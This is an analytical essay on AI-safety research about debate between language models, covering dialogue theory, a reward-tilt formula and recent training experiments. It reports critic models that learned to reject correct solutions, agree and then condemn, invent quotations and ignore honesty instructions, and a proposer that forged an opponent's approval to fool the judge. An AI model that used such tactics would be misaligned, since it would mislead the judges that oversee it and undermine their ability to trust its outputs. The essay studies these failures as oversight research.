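In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) connect Walton and Krabbe's types of dialogue to debates between language models. They compare persuasion dialogue to competitive debate, in which each model defends an assigned answer, and inquiry to their own collaborative version, in which the models supply missing evidence and accept each other's correct points.

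Neither comparison is exact. Under the formal definition, a competitive debater is rewarded when the judge adopts its answer and gets nothing for convincing its opponent, so the game is a debate before a third party. The collaborative debaters start with opposing beliefs, whereas an inquiry usually starts from an open question. Still, the comparisons help separate two changes that could make a debate less like the inquiry its developers want.

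Developers choose the first shift, from inquiry to persuasion, when they set two models against each other. This shift can be legitimate if the contest exposes errors that a cooperative search would miss. Krabbe points out that inquiries often contain stretches in which one party tries to convince the other, and Plato's dialogues contain many of them.

The first change has a drawback even if the debaters never quarrel. In an inquiry, participants may use only premises they have established as true, but in a persuasion dialogue they may use any premise the other side accepts. Two copies of one model are likely to share some false beliefs, so they could accept the same false premise, argue from it politely and give the judge a wrong answer.

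Nobody chooses the second change, from persuasion to quarrel, because developers have no use for a critic that ignores good answers. If training produces one, it is a by-product of rewarding wins.

### Can a model quarrel without anger?

Walton describes the quarrel largely in terms of feeling. If a quarrel requires anger, then a model can quarrel only if it has emotions, which we cannot determine from a transcript. Eristic discussion requires only skill. Davies discusses a passage in which Schopenhauer compares the art of winning arguments to fencing. When a quarrel leads to a duel, the fencing master does not consider who was right. A model could likewise learn which attacks succeed without feeling anything towards its opponent.

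A quarrel without anger would have less value than a human one. Walton sets the irrelevant and circular arguments in a quarrel against the benefit of venting feelings and repairing a relationship. Two AI debaters that have no feelings to vent and will never meet again would still produce those arguments, but without that benefit.

*Dialectic* (2014) cites the scholar G. B. Kerferd's point that Plato used the word "eristic" both for the attitude of someone seeking victory and for the art that provides the means to win. A reader of AI debates could likewise examine a debater's motive or how it argues.

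Motive is a poor guide to whether a debater is quarrelling. Under a zero-sum reward, training pushes every debater towards winning, including one that wins by giving a correct proof. If aiming to win made an argument a quarrel, that debater would be quarrelling too. Motives can also mislead in human arguments. In an example from Walton and Macagno, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain exaggerate the problem, and Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Her board seat is a good reason to check her arguments, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

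A reader can list from the transcript what each debater has asserted, granted and withdrawn, and which objections it has left unanswered. Because these commitments are public, the reader doesn't need a theory of the model's inner life.

Using concessions to tell a quarrel from hard argument takes care. A critic that never concedes may never have met a good reply, so the reader has to know the subject well enough to find any points where it should have conceded. A debater can also grant something trivial to look fair. Krabbe and van Laar mention the related tactic of persuading onlookers that the other party is the one quarrelling.

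Their definition of strategy creates a harder problem, because a strategy includes what a speaker would have done if the conversation had gone differently, and a transcript records only one course. With human debaters, the transcript is usually the only evidence. With a model, researchers can return to the same point in the debate, replace the proposer's weak reply with a strong one and see whether the critic gives way. If the critic presses the same charge against both replies, they have good evidence that it isn't responding to reasons.

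### A shift within a debate and a change over training

The classical theory describes a single conversation that starts as one type and becomes another. Training can also produce a change between checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that researchers save as training proceeds. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the critic drops a charge once the proposer has answered it, but at a late one it opens with an invented error and defends it to the end. The late transcript contains no shift, because the critic quarrels from the first line, so a reader can see the change only by comparing the two transcripts.

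Walton's test for shifts would not detect this if the reader applied it to the late transcript alone. The first step is to identify the kind of dialogue the parties originally meant to have, and the critic's opening suggests a quarrel. If the dialogue was a quarrel from the start and remained one, the reader would find no shift to criticize.

To cover this case, the reader has to judge each transcript by the developers' purpose, not by what the debaters seem to be doing at the start. Krabbe and van Laar already allow this because they leave the choice of norms open.

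Applying the theory also requires comparing strategies rather than single conversations. A checkpoint's weights determine how the model tends to respond in any situation, so they are close to a strategy in Krabbe and van Laar's sense, except that chance also affects the choice of words. Training changes this strategy, and the worrying change is from an appropriate strategy to an assertive one. Researchers can look for it by sampling many debates at each checkpoint and counting how often the critic answers or accepts a good objection.

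A comparison of how often critics from different checkpoints concede must hold the opponent fixed. In self-play, both sides change together, so a critic may concede less often because the proposer's replies have got worse or because its own criticisms have got better. Giving every checkpoint's critic the same solutions and replies rules out the first explanation, and checking whether each criticism is correct tests the second.

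Walton's question about consent does not clearly apply across checkpoints. The change comes from a weight update between debates, which neither debater can accept or reject. Only the developers can refuse it, by changing the reward or going back to an earlier checkpoint.

The two kinds of change can also occur together. Training might produce a critic that argues fairly while it is winning but turns to attack when the proposer's answer is too good. Each debate the critic was losing would then contain a classical shift, and comparing checkpoints would show that training had made these shifts more common.

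## Why a reward for winning favours quarrelsome moves, and what pulls the other way

Over thousands of training rounds, a critic can drift from fair argument into quarrelling without anyone intending it. This requires only that the judge keep making the same mistakes and that some moves win more often because of them.

### How training spreads a winning move

A judge that cannot check every step of a long proof still has to vote. It may rely on easily read cues, such as how certain the critic sounds, how many objections it lists or which side spoke last. These cues carry some information, because a critic that has found a real error will often sound certain, but a critic can sound just as certain after finding nothing. If harsh critiques lead the judge to reject correct solutions slightly more often than measured critiques do, harsh critiques will win more often and training will make them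 more common. The judge will keep making the same mistake because it is frozen.

This process favours whatever sways the judge, which need not be quarrelling. If the judge gave too much credit to courtesy, training would produce courteous critics with equally empty objections. The prediction that debaters will turn quarrelsome therefore depends on the assumption that confidence and repeated attack sway judges more than they should. That is plausible when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, but it needs testing for each judge. The choice of judge can make a large difference. When Chen and colleagues prompted two models to compete on an error-detection task, changing which of the two also acted as judge moved the score by more than 20 points out of 100.

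When a solution is correct, the critic gains only if the judge wrongly rejects it. As the proposer improves, more of its solutions are correct, so the critic gains less from skill at finding errors and more from any trick that gets correct solutions rejected.

### A formula for the effect

Developers often limit how far training can move a model, so that it does not lose abilities it already has. They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's outputs become less like those of the starting model. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If the starting model produces an output y with probability p₀(y) and the trained model produces it with probability p(y), then

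KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise.

Now let r(y) be the chance that output y wins for the debater in training, and let β be the strength of the hold. Training looks for the probabilities p that make the average of r, minus β times the divergence, as large as possible. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that there is exactly one best answer:

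p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The new probability p* of an output is proportional to its old probability times an exponential factor that depends on how often it wins. To prove this, let Z be the sum of these products over all outputs, so that dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting p* into the definition of KL shows that the quantity to maximise equals β log Z − β KL(p‖p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when p equals p*.

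Physicists know p* as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the effect as an exponential tilt. This kind of training keeps the starting model's tendencies but shifts them towards whatever earns reward.

### A worked example

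As an invented example, suppose 2% of a critic's critiques are quarrelsome at the start of training. Those critiques win 70% of the time, and the others win 50%. According to the formula, training multiplies the odds of a quarrelsome critique by exp((0.70 − 0.50)/β). At β = 0.05 that factor is exp(4), or about 55, which raises the quarrelsome share from 2% to just over half.

If the proposer learns a rebuttal that cuts the quarrelsome critique's win rate to 45%, the exponent becomes negative, and training makes the critique rarer than it was at the start.

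| Strength of the hold (β) | Quarrelsome share if it wins 70% | Quarrelsome share if it wins 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A weaker hold amplifies the effect of the judge's preference on the critic, whether the judge favours unfair attacks or penalises them. If such attacks sway the judge, relaxing the hold from 0.1 to 0.02 makes the critic go from quarrelling occasionally to doing almost nothing else. If they count against the critic, the same change nearly eliminates them.

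The proposer also has to give the rebuttal reliably. If the proposer gives it in only half of the debates, the quarrelsome critique still wins 57.5% of the time, and its share at β = 0.05 rises to about 8%. The critique's advantage disappears only when the proposer rebuts four attacks out of five.

The formula describes the best possible outcome of training, which a real run may not reach. It also assumes that each output can be adjusted separately, whereas a language model's weights affect many outputs at once. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the case where a model cannot represent the ideal mixture and the reward is simply pass or fail. As the hold weakens, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model, and the easiest way to score well is often to put nearly all the probability on a single successful output. A critic might then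 settle on one stock attack instead of varying its attacks. The paper's prediction is qualitative, so it does not indicate how weak the hold would have to be in a debate.

### When the opponent learns too

The example kept the win rates fixed, but in self-play they change as the other side learns. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out a two-player version of the formula. Each side's best probabilities depend on what the other side tends to do, so two equations have to hold at once. The KL penalty on each side guarantees that these equations have exactly one solution.

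*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed training language models on a game of this kind. A model's reward is the chance that people prefer its response to an opponent's, minus a KL penalty. In an idealised setting that treats each response's probability separately, the algorithm approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of steps. Debates have several turns and sometimes unequal roles, so this result only loosely supports the expectation that debate training will converge.

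Without such a guarantee, training could go in cycles. Irving and colleagues worry that both debaters could become honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. The same could happen with quarrelling. A proposer that never meets a spurious critique gets no reward for knowing how to answer one, so it may lose that skill until spurious critiques work again.

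### A debate that tells the judge nothing

Chen and colleagues ask what competition guarantees before considering a particular judge's habits. In their model, a question has two possible answers, the debaters take opposite sides, and each debater's payoff is the probability that the judge adopts its answer. The judge sees both debaters' opening explanations (X₀) and then the messages they exchange (M). R₀ is the lowest error rate the judge could achieve from X₀ alone.

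They prove that the judge's best guaranteed error rate after a competitive debate is also R₀. It can't be higher, because the judge can always ignore the messages and do no worse than before. The proof that it can't be lower relies on what economists call a babbling equilibrium. The debaters' payoffs depend only on the verdict, and the verdict depends on what the judge reads. Each debater can therefore choose the messages that work best on this judge, whichever answer is true, and neither can gain by letting the truth influence its choice. Such messages tell the judge nothing new about the answer.

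Such an equilibrium exists for every judge, so opposed rewards alone cannot guarantee that a debate will help. But this is a worst-case result, and the same game may have other equilibria in which the messages are informative. Chen and colleagues accept that earlier experiments by Khan's team and Kenton's team found settings where competitive debate did help a judge. Chen's team regards the fabricated evidence and overconfident claims in its own transcripts as consistent with a bad equilibrium, although those debaters were following prompts and had not been trained in the game.

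The result is also less damaging to debate than it may appear, because it assumes an ideal judge who draws every possible conclusion from the available evidence. Such a judge would gain nothing from hearing that line 12 of a proof divides by zero, since it already has the proof, but a real judge may have missed the error. Debate is supposed to help by finding arguments that the judge can check but could not have found, and a theorem about ideal judges leaves out that benefit.

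Chen and colleagues rank competitive debate below a collaborative version in which each debater aims to give the judge new information about the answer. But they judge competition by its worst equilibrium for the judge and collaboration by its best, so the comparison isn't like-for-like. They also assume that the collaborators already have this aim, and developers have no simple way to reward it on questions without an answer key.

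Even so, the theorem identifies a real gap in the incentives. With a fixed judge, each player's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game. If an informative equilibrium and a babbling one both exist, the debaters expect the same reward in both, so the reward does not steer training towards the one that helps the judge.

If training holds debaters near their starting model, that model might determine whether they become candid or quarrelsome. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, studied small zero-sum games with many equally good equilibria, using a method that holds each player near a slowly changing reference strategy. When the reference was placed at a chosen equilibrium, self-play reached it with an average error of 0.007 in the strategy's coordinates. The outcome depended on the reference, not on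 where the players started. If this carries over to language models, holding debaters near a candid model could favour a candid equilibrium. But games small enough to solve exactly are weak evidence for this, and a persistent bias in the judge would still reward one kind of move more.

### Why cheap attacks might not pay

Irving and colleagues expect competition to favour honesty because they think lies are harder to defend than to refute. If they are right, both debaters at equilibrium will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In the invented example, the opponent's rebuttal would make the quarrelsome critique win less often than honest ones.

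Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game about a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and Bob says that it shows a dog. Alice points to a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit the eye is there, so he says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further claims that must fit the rest of the picture, until the dispute narrows to a single pixel that Alice can reveal. They played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie successfully once the players knew how it worked.

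Bob loses because he tells a specific lie that the pixel disproves. Many quarrelsome critiques are less specific. A critic that calls a proof inadequate, sloppy and far below an acceptable standard may not have made any claim definite enough to disprove. The proposer can ask which step fails, but this helps only if the judge penalises the critic for not answering.

The argument for honesty therefore depends on a judge that penalises bad moves once the other side exposes them. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if its opponent exposes a single flaw, even if the debater made several other points. A critic that raised ten objections, nine of them spurious, could then lose over any of the nine. Competitive human debaters face nearly the opposite incentive, since they lose credit for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues admit that a judge may find their rule unnatural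 and still believe an emotionally powerful point after seeing that a weaker one was misleading.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that if judges automatically vote against anyone caught lying, and lies are easier to refute than truths, then optimal debaters never lie. The paper's experiment had no automatic penalty, so judges could weigh a lie alongside everything else.

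The judge must also be able to recognise a good refutation. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead a judge to reject a sound reply to a false statement. Technical arguments can also be hard to judge. In their example, the debaters narrow a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long to one inference about "free functors". A judge who has never heard of a functor might still check the logic of that inference, but might also miss a hidden flaw.

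Even with a good judge, the debaters must be about equally strong, or the better one may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Giving both the same weights helps, but one role can still be harder than the other. The debaters must also play close to optimally, and Irving and colleagues call their hope for honest behaviour near the equilibrium "far from a solid argument".

A debater that expects to lose has a reason to misbehave. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large, risky fight, because losing by many points is no worse than losing by a few. Irving and colleagues expect the same in a debate where only the verdict counts. The debater may gamble on a subtle argument that turns out to matter, but it may also gamble on a misleading attack. It gains nothing by conceding in such a debate. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a scoring system that is not zero-sum, in which an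 honest concession can be better than persisting with a lie.

### When a lie is easy and its refutation is not

The original argument also assumed enormous computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the honest debater might need to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. A dishonest debater with less to compute could win simply because the honest one ran out of time.

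*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers below x into ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. At least one of the claims about the ranges must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Barnes reported it in 2020 from debates between people.

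In this position, an honest critic can say only that there is a mistake somewhere. A judge would struggle to tell that from a spurious critique. Penalising every vague objection would punish some honest critics, but quarrelsome critics would benefit if the judge accepted such objections.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks one where it thinks the estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that claim, and human judgement settles the last claim. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimate was, but only if it was right about the direction.

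Suppose the prover presents ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the prover gets little reward. The prover no longer gains by hiding a flaw from everyone, because it has to know where the estimator is wrong to get a larger reward.

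The main theorem requires that the honest prover can answer the smaller claims and that arguments do not depend too delicately on any of them. For example, if two thirds of published studies say a drug works, overturning fewer than a sixth of all the studies would still leave a majority in favour. Under these conditions, the prover answers almost all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's authors have since corrected it.

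### What happened when models trained on the game

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover and estimator on questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long passages. Both roles began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and stronger models judged the final claims in place of a human. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every iteration on the squared error of its probabilities, but trained the prover only every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The main run lasted at most 100 iterations, so the prover had no more than about 20 updates.

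Neither model learned what the theory required. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and its errors kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. In one transcript from a run with a three-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near one half throughout. An eight-billion-parameter model took four days to run 120 iterations and showed no clear improvement either.

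Guan and Hou's measurements support a more modest conclusion than their abstract, which says that agents converged on strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. The prover's divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, and Guan and Hou themselves say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved in much the same way. The prover had barely changed, so it had not learned to exploit the estimator. In terms of the formula, the reward had hardly tilted the starting probabilities.

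Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may be unable to find an equilibrium even when that equilibrium has good incentives. Their results fit that view, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that small models received a noisy reward and too few updates. Although Guan and Hou call the failure structural, they list model size, shallow debates and weak supervision of the smaller claims as likely contributors, and their experiments do not separate these causes. They do not think their results refute the theory.

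The theory offers a way to detect this kind of failure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if the prover cannot support its answers, a capable estimator can keep the prover's average reward below a known threshold. In Guan and Hou's runs, the reward stayed near or below zero, so developers watching it would have had no reason to think training had worked.

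## What critics learned in reinforcement-learning runs

Guan and Hou's prover hardly changed during training, so its transcripts can't show what a reward for winning does to a debater. In two other experiments from 2026, the debaters changed a good deal. Both experiments used mathematics problems with known answers and a frozen model as the judge, and both gave the critic a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Kenton and colleagues ran the larger experiment at Google DeepMind. A small team ran the other, training the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, and Kenton and colleagues discuss it as concurrent work.

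### Agreement followed by condemnation

The Qwen team used the harder questions from MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems. One model learned both roles, proposer and critic, through self-play. The judge was usually Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, though the team also tried a frozen copy of Qwen3-30B. In short debates, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic responded. In long debates, the proposer then replied and the critic responded again, so the critic had the last word in both. For comparison, the team trained one proposer with a judge but no critic, and another that was rewarded using an answer key.

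The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, proposers trained with either form of debate did better than the one trained without a critic and worse than the one trained on the answer key. With the Qwen judge, the four runs gave similar results. Qwen could already classify solutions almost perfectly when training began, so a critic had little to add.

In long debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after about the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

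The team found in the transcripts that the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, whatever its merits. It repeatedly called solutions incomplete and "not sufficient as a proof". In the long debates it used what the team calls a back-stab. It first agreed that the solution appeared correct, waited for the proposer's reply, and then declared in capitals at the end that the solution was incorrect.

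The complaint about incomplete proofs relies on the same confusion as the Mexican War argument, because the team scored solutions by their answers, not by whether their proofs were complete.

The team blames the rules of the game. The critic gains only from rejection, so it has no incentive to be honest, and because it speaks last, the proposer can't expose a false charge. The team saw the same pattern with both judges and expects it with other models. This explanation is plausible, but the runs don't show how much the critic's reward and the speaking order each contributed.

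These results come from a single random seed. The team admits that it was to some extent aiming for a positive result, and that it put more work into the debate prompts than into the lone proposer's. The experiment also lacked controls, such as a critic that doesn't learn. These caveats mostly weaken the claim that debate beat the lone proposer. The critic's behaviour is plain from the transcripts, though we can't tell from one seed how often training would produce it. The debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth. The team didn't test the note's effect, but the critic still condemned correct solutions despite it.

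### The DeepMind runs

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the main debates, the critic replied once, under a word limit.

With debate, the proposer's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The critic made a more important difference after the peak. Without it, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. With it, accuracy stayed near its peak and the verdicts remained reliable for much longer. This is valuable on tasks without an answer key,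 where nobody can see the peak and stop training there.

The two-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so some of the delay in judge hacking could come from slower learning. A run without a critic at the lower rate would test this, but they report none.

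The proposer trained without a critic learned to write comments into its solutions as if it were the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 in the morning, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon, so the right answer is 704. The proposer then wrote comments from "Bob", the critic's name in these experiments, in which he approved each step and admitted that he "can't find flaws". This invented concession helped persuade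 the judge to accept the solution.

Late in training, real critics mostly raised two kinds of objection. Some objections pointed to steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, and the judge found these convincing. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

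One debate shows a critic doing what the developers hoped for. The problem was to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. The proposer worked out a lower limit for one sum and assumed it could be reached. The critic replied that at this limit, an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one real solution. The objection was correct, and it exposed a mistake that a rough check of the number would have missed, because the proposer's answer was about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge tried at length to find the minimum itself and failed, but it could verify the critic's point and voted against the solution.

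In another debate, the proposer correctly found the values of x that make three logarithmic expressions a geometric sequence. The critic accused the proposer of contradicting itself and called that the "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase the critic's instructions reserved for solutions it thought were wrong. The judge went through the algebra and dismissed the charge. A fussy critic could have asked instead whether one of the resulting sequences, −2, 0, 0, counts as geometric, since some textbooks exclude zeros.

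By the end of training, the critic's instructions made little difference. The default prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and instructed it to confirm any correct solution. A second prompt instructed it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that it was correct. Early critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but late ones rarely did, and they behaved the same way under either prompt. Confirming a solution lowers the critic's reward, so training taught it to ignore the instruction to confirm correct ones.

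Critics late in training might have stopped conceding because they couldn't recognise correct solutions. To test whether the model could learn to do this, Kenton and colleagues trained a separate critic with the true labels. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but this doesn't prove that a debating critic knew a particular solution was right when it attacked it. When the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

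The researchers also matched proposers and critics from nearby checkpoints. Later critics won more often against a fixed proposer during roughly the first quarter of training, while proposers kept improving against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through. Neither side showed clear signs of cycling. The critics therefore became better at winning, but win rates don't measure how much of the gain came from finding faults and how much from applying pressure.

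### A judge that could barely check

The critic behaved much worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge. They turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic relied mainly on bluffs, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes.

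*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why some judges give way. The paper tested debate on code and logic tasks, without any training, using five pairings of debater and judge. Debate helped in three. In the other two, the judges checked the solution much less often after a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as testimony instead of a claim to verify. A judge can easily expose an invented quotation by looking for it in the solution, but a judge that takes the critic's word won't look. The weakened DeepMind judge also had very little room to check.

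When Kenton and colleagues let the proposer reply, it also began using bold type and capitals and accusing the critic. In a fairly mild example from about a third of the way through training, the critic asked the judge to examine the proposer's calculation of a derivative, without naming any error. The proposer answered that the critic "misrepresents my argument" and called the critique "baseless", but it also explained why the derivative was right. The judge correctly voted for the proposer. The dispute had no bearing on the final answer, which followed from a few lines of algebra that did not use the derivative.

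The researchers also told one proposer to give wrong but convincing answers. Over the course of training, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Correct solutions evidently won more often than planned mistakes, so the reward discouraged the proposer from lying. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this because the judge believed them.

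### Which moves were illicit

Walton's test, which Žagar quotes, depends on the goal of the original dialogue, which here is a correct verdict on the proposer's final answer. It also depends on who agreed to the change, and this is less simple than it was in the Canadian parliament. The DeepMind judge was warned in its instructions that the critic had to look for flaws even in correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues write in their shorter account that a critic may lie without breaking the protocol, and compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

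The comparison with attorneys excuses one-sidedness better than it excuses fabrication, since an attorney may argue for a guilty client but may not invent evidence. Even if the developers accept that some critics will lie, a particular lie can still lead the judge to the wrong verdict, so a move's effect on the verdict is the better guide to whether it was legitimate.

Pointing out a real fault is clearly fair. The critic that exposed the unreachable minimum tried to win by giving the judge a reason that bore on the answer, so the exchange remained a persuasion dialogue, working as it should. Complaints about skipped steps are usually fair too, since a gap in the working may hide a mistake. They become unfair when the critic treats the gap as proof that the answer is wrong, as the Qwen critic did when it kept demanding a complete proof.

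Nitpicking is a way to score points, but it is mostly harmless before a competent judge. Whether a problem means real or complex numbers can occasionally change the answer. The standard DeepMind judge usually gave the point little weight, so the debate could still reach its goal of a correct verdict. The capitals and bold type are not improper in themselves either. Walton accepts that some stages of a debate may allow highly emotional argument of doubtful relevance.

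When a critic invents a quotation, it commits the proposer to a claim the proposer never made, and the judge then votes on a solution that nobody wrote. Walton and Macagno (2011), in *Quotations and Presumptions*, link the manipulation of quotations to the straw man fallacy, in which a speaker attacks a distorted version of the opponent's position. A single bluff that the judge rejects, like the one about the geometric sequence, is a bad argument, but the debate can still test the solution. It no longer does so when critics bluff routinely and the judge believes them.

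The Qwen critic's change of mind also fails. A critic may properly withdraw a concession if the proposer's reply reveals a new error, and Krabbe would allow that with a small penalty. But this critic gave no new reason, and it faced no penalty because the debate ended before the proposer could point out the contradiction. The early agreement also made the shift harder to anticipate, since a proposer that reads "the proposal appears correct" has nothing to rebut.

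Personal accusations are harder to classify. If a critic has invented a quotation, the proposer's best reply is to tell the judge, which both attacks the critic's conduct and answers the objection. But an accusation that the proposer could make against any critique belongs to a quarrel. Kenton and colleagues don't report how many of the accusations were deserved. The exchange resembles the cascade that Walton describes, but here a debater may reply in kind without any anger, to win a share of the judge's votes. It also did less damage than a human quarrel might. With the rebuttal added, the weakened judge focused more on the mathematics and its verdicts were more reliable.

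These judgements apply to kinds of moves, and the evidence doesn't show how common each kind was. Kenton and colleagues say their reading of the transcripts was partly automated. They give percentages for the lone proposer's imaginary voices, but for the critics they use words such as "rarely" and "routinely".

### Worse arguments and better answers

In both experiments, the critics became more quarrelsome and the proposer's answers improved. The judge's verdicts got worse in the long Qwen debates but held up well in the main DeepMind runs. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B had nearly mastered its problems before training, and think this led the other team to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. A critic has few honest ways to win when most of the solutions it faces are correct. But the judges, word limits and number of turns also differed, so we can't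 tell from the comparison which difference kept the DeepMind judge's verdicts sound. Giving the critic the last word can't be enough by itself to make a judge's verdicts worse, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind debates.

A proposer can learn mathematics even as the verdicts get worse, partly because of how the Qwen team's training method uses rewards. For each question, the method samples eight debates and compares the proposer's reward in each with the average of the eight. A low average does no harm as long as correct solutions still win more often than incorrect ones.

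In an invented example, 90 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge swayed by a harsh critic accepts nine of the correct solutions and rejects everything else. Only 19 of its 100 verdicts are right, and its Matthews correlation is about 0.1, so it looks almost useless. Yet the judge rewards only correct solutions, so the proposer still has a reason to get the answer right, even though it will probably lose.

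The lone proposer's tricks do more harm than the critic's bluffs because they lead the judge to accept wrong solutions. When the proposer invents an opponent's approval and the judge accepts a wrong solution, training makes both the trick and the wrong answer more likely. A bluff that gets a correct solution rejected wastes a good example but doesn't directly reward a bad one. This would change if bluffs worked better against correct solutions than against wrong ones. A proposer might then learn, for instance, to leave out steps because each one gave the critic something to misquote.

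Learning can also stop if the judge rejects too many correct solutions. If all eight attempts at a question lose, each reward equals the average and the proposer learns nothing from them. If correct solutions win only 10% of the time, eight correct attempts will all lose in about 43% of cases. Something like this happened in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, in which the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Their algorithm is proprietary, so this mechanism may not explain the collapse, but quarrelling can clearly become bad enough to damage the answers.

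The results also don't show that quarrelling caused the improvement. Both teams compared proposers with and without a critic, and the trained critics both bluffed and found real errors. Kenton and colleagues report that frozen critics did no better than no critic, so training the critic seems to have mattered in their setting. The Qwen team mentions forthcoming work by others that suggests the reverse. In the most informative run, the critic was told to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer's accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debate, while the judge did worse. The extra dishonesty apparently didn't affect the proposer's peak accuracy. Nobody has yet compared a trained critic that bluffs with an equally skilled one that concedes when it should.

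Whether the training served its original goal depends on what the developers wanted from the debate. If they wanted the judge to reach the truth about each solution, the long Qwen debates and the bluffs before the weakened DeepMind judge blocked that goal. If they wanted a proposer that gives better answers, both experiments served it. Kenton and colleagues choose the second goal. They keep only the proposer's first answer when they deploy the model, and say they mostly don't care what the critic does as long as that answer is correct and aligned. The Qwen team raises the same defence more tentatively, and still regards the critic's behaviour as an important flaw.

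The defence is reasonable for the mathematics in these experiments, where an answer key confirmed that the proposer had improved. It is weaker for the tasks debate is meant for, which have no answer key. Developers would have to rely on the judge's verdicts to learn whether training had worked, and a quarrelsome critic makes those verdicts less trustworthy. They would have the same problem if they later used full debates to check the model's answers.

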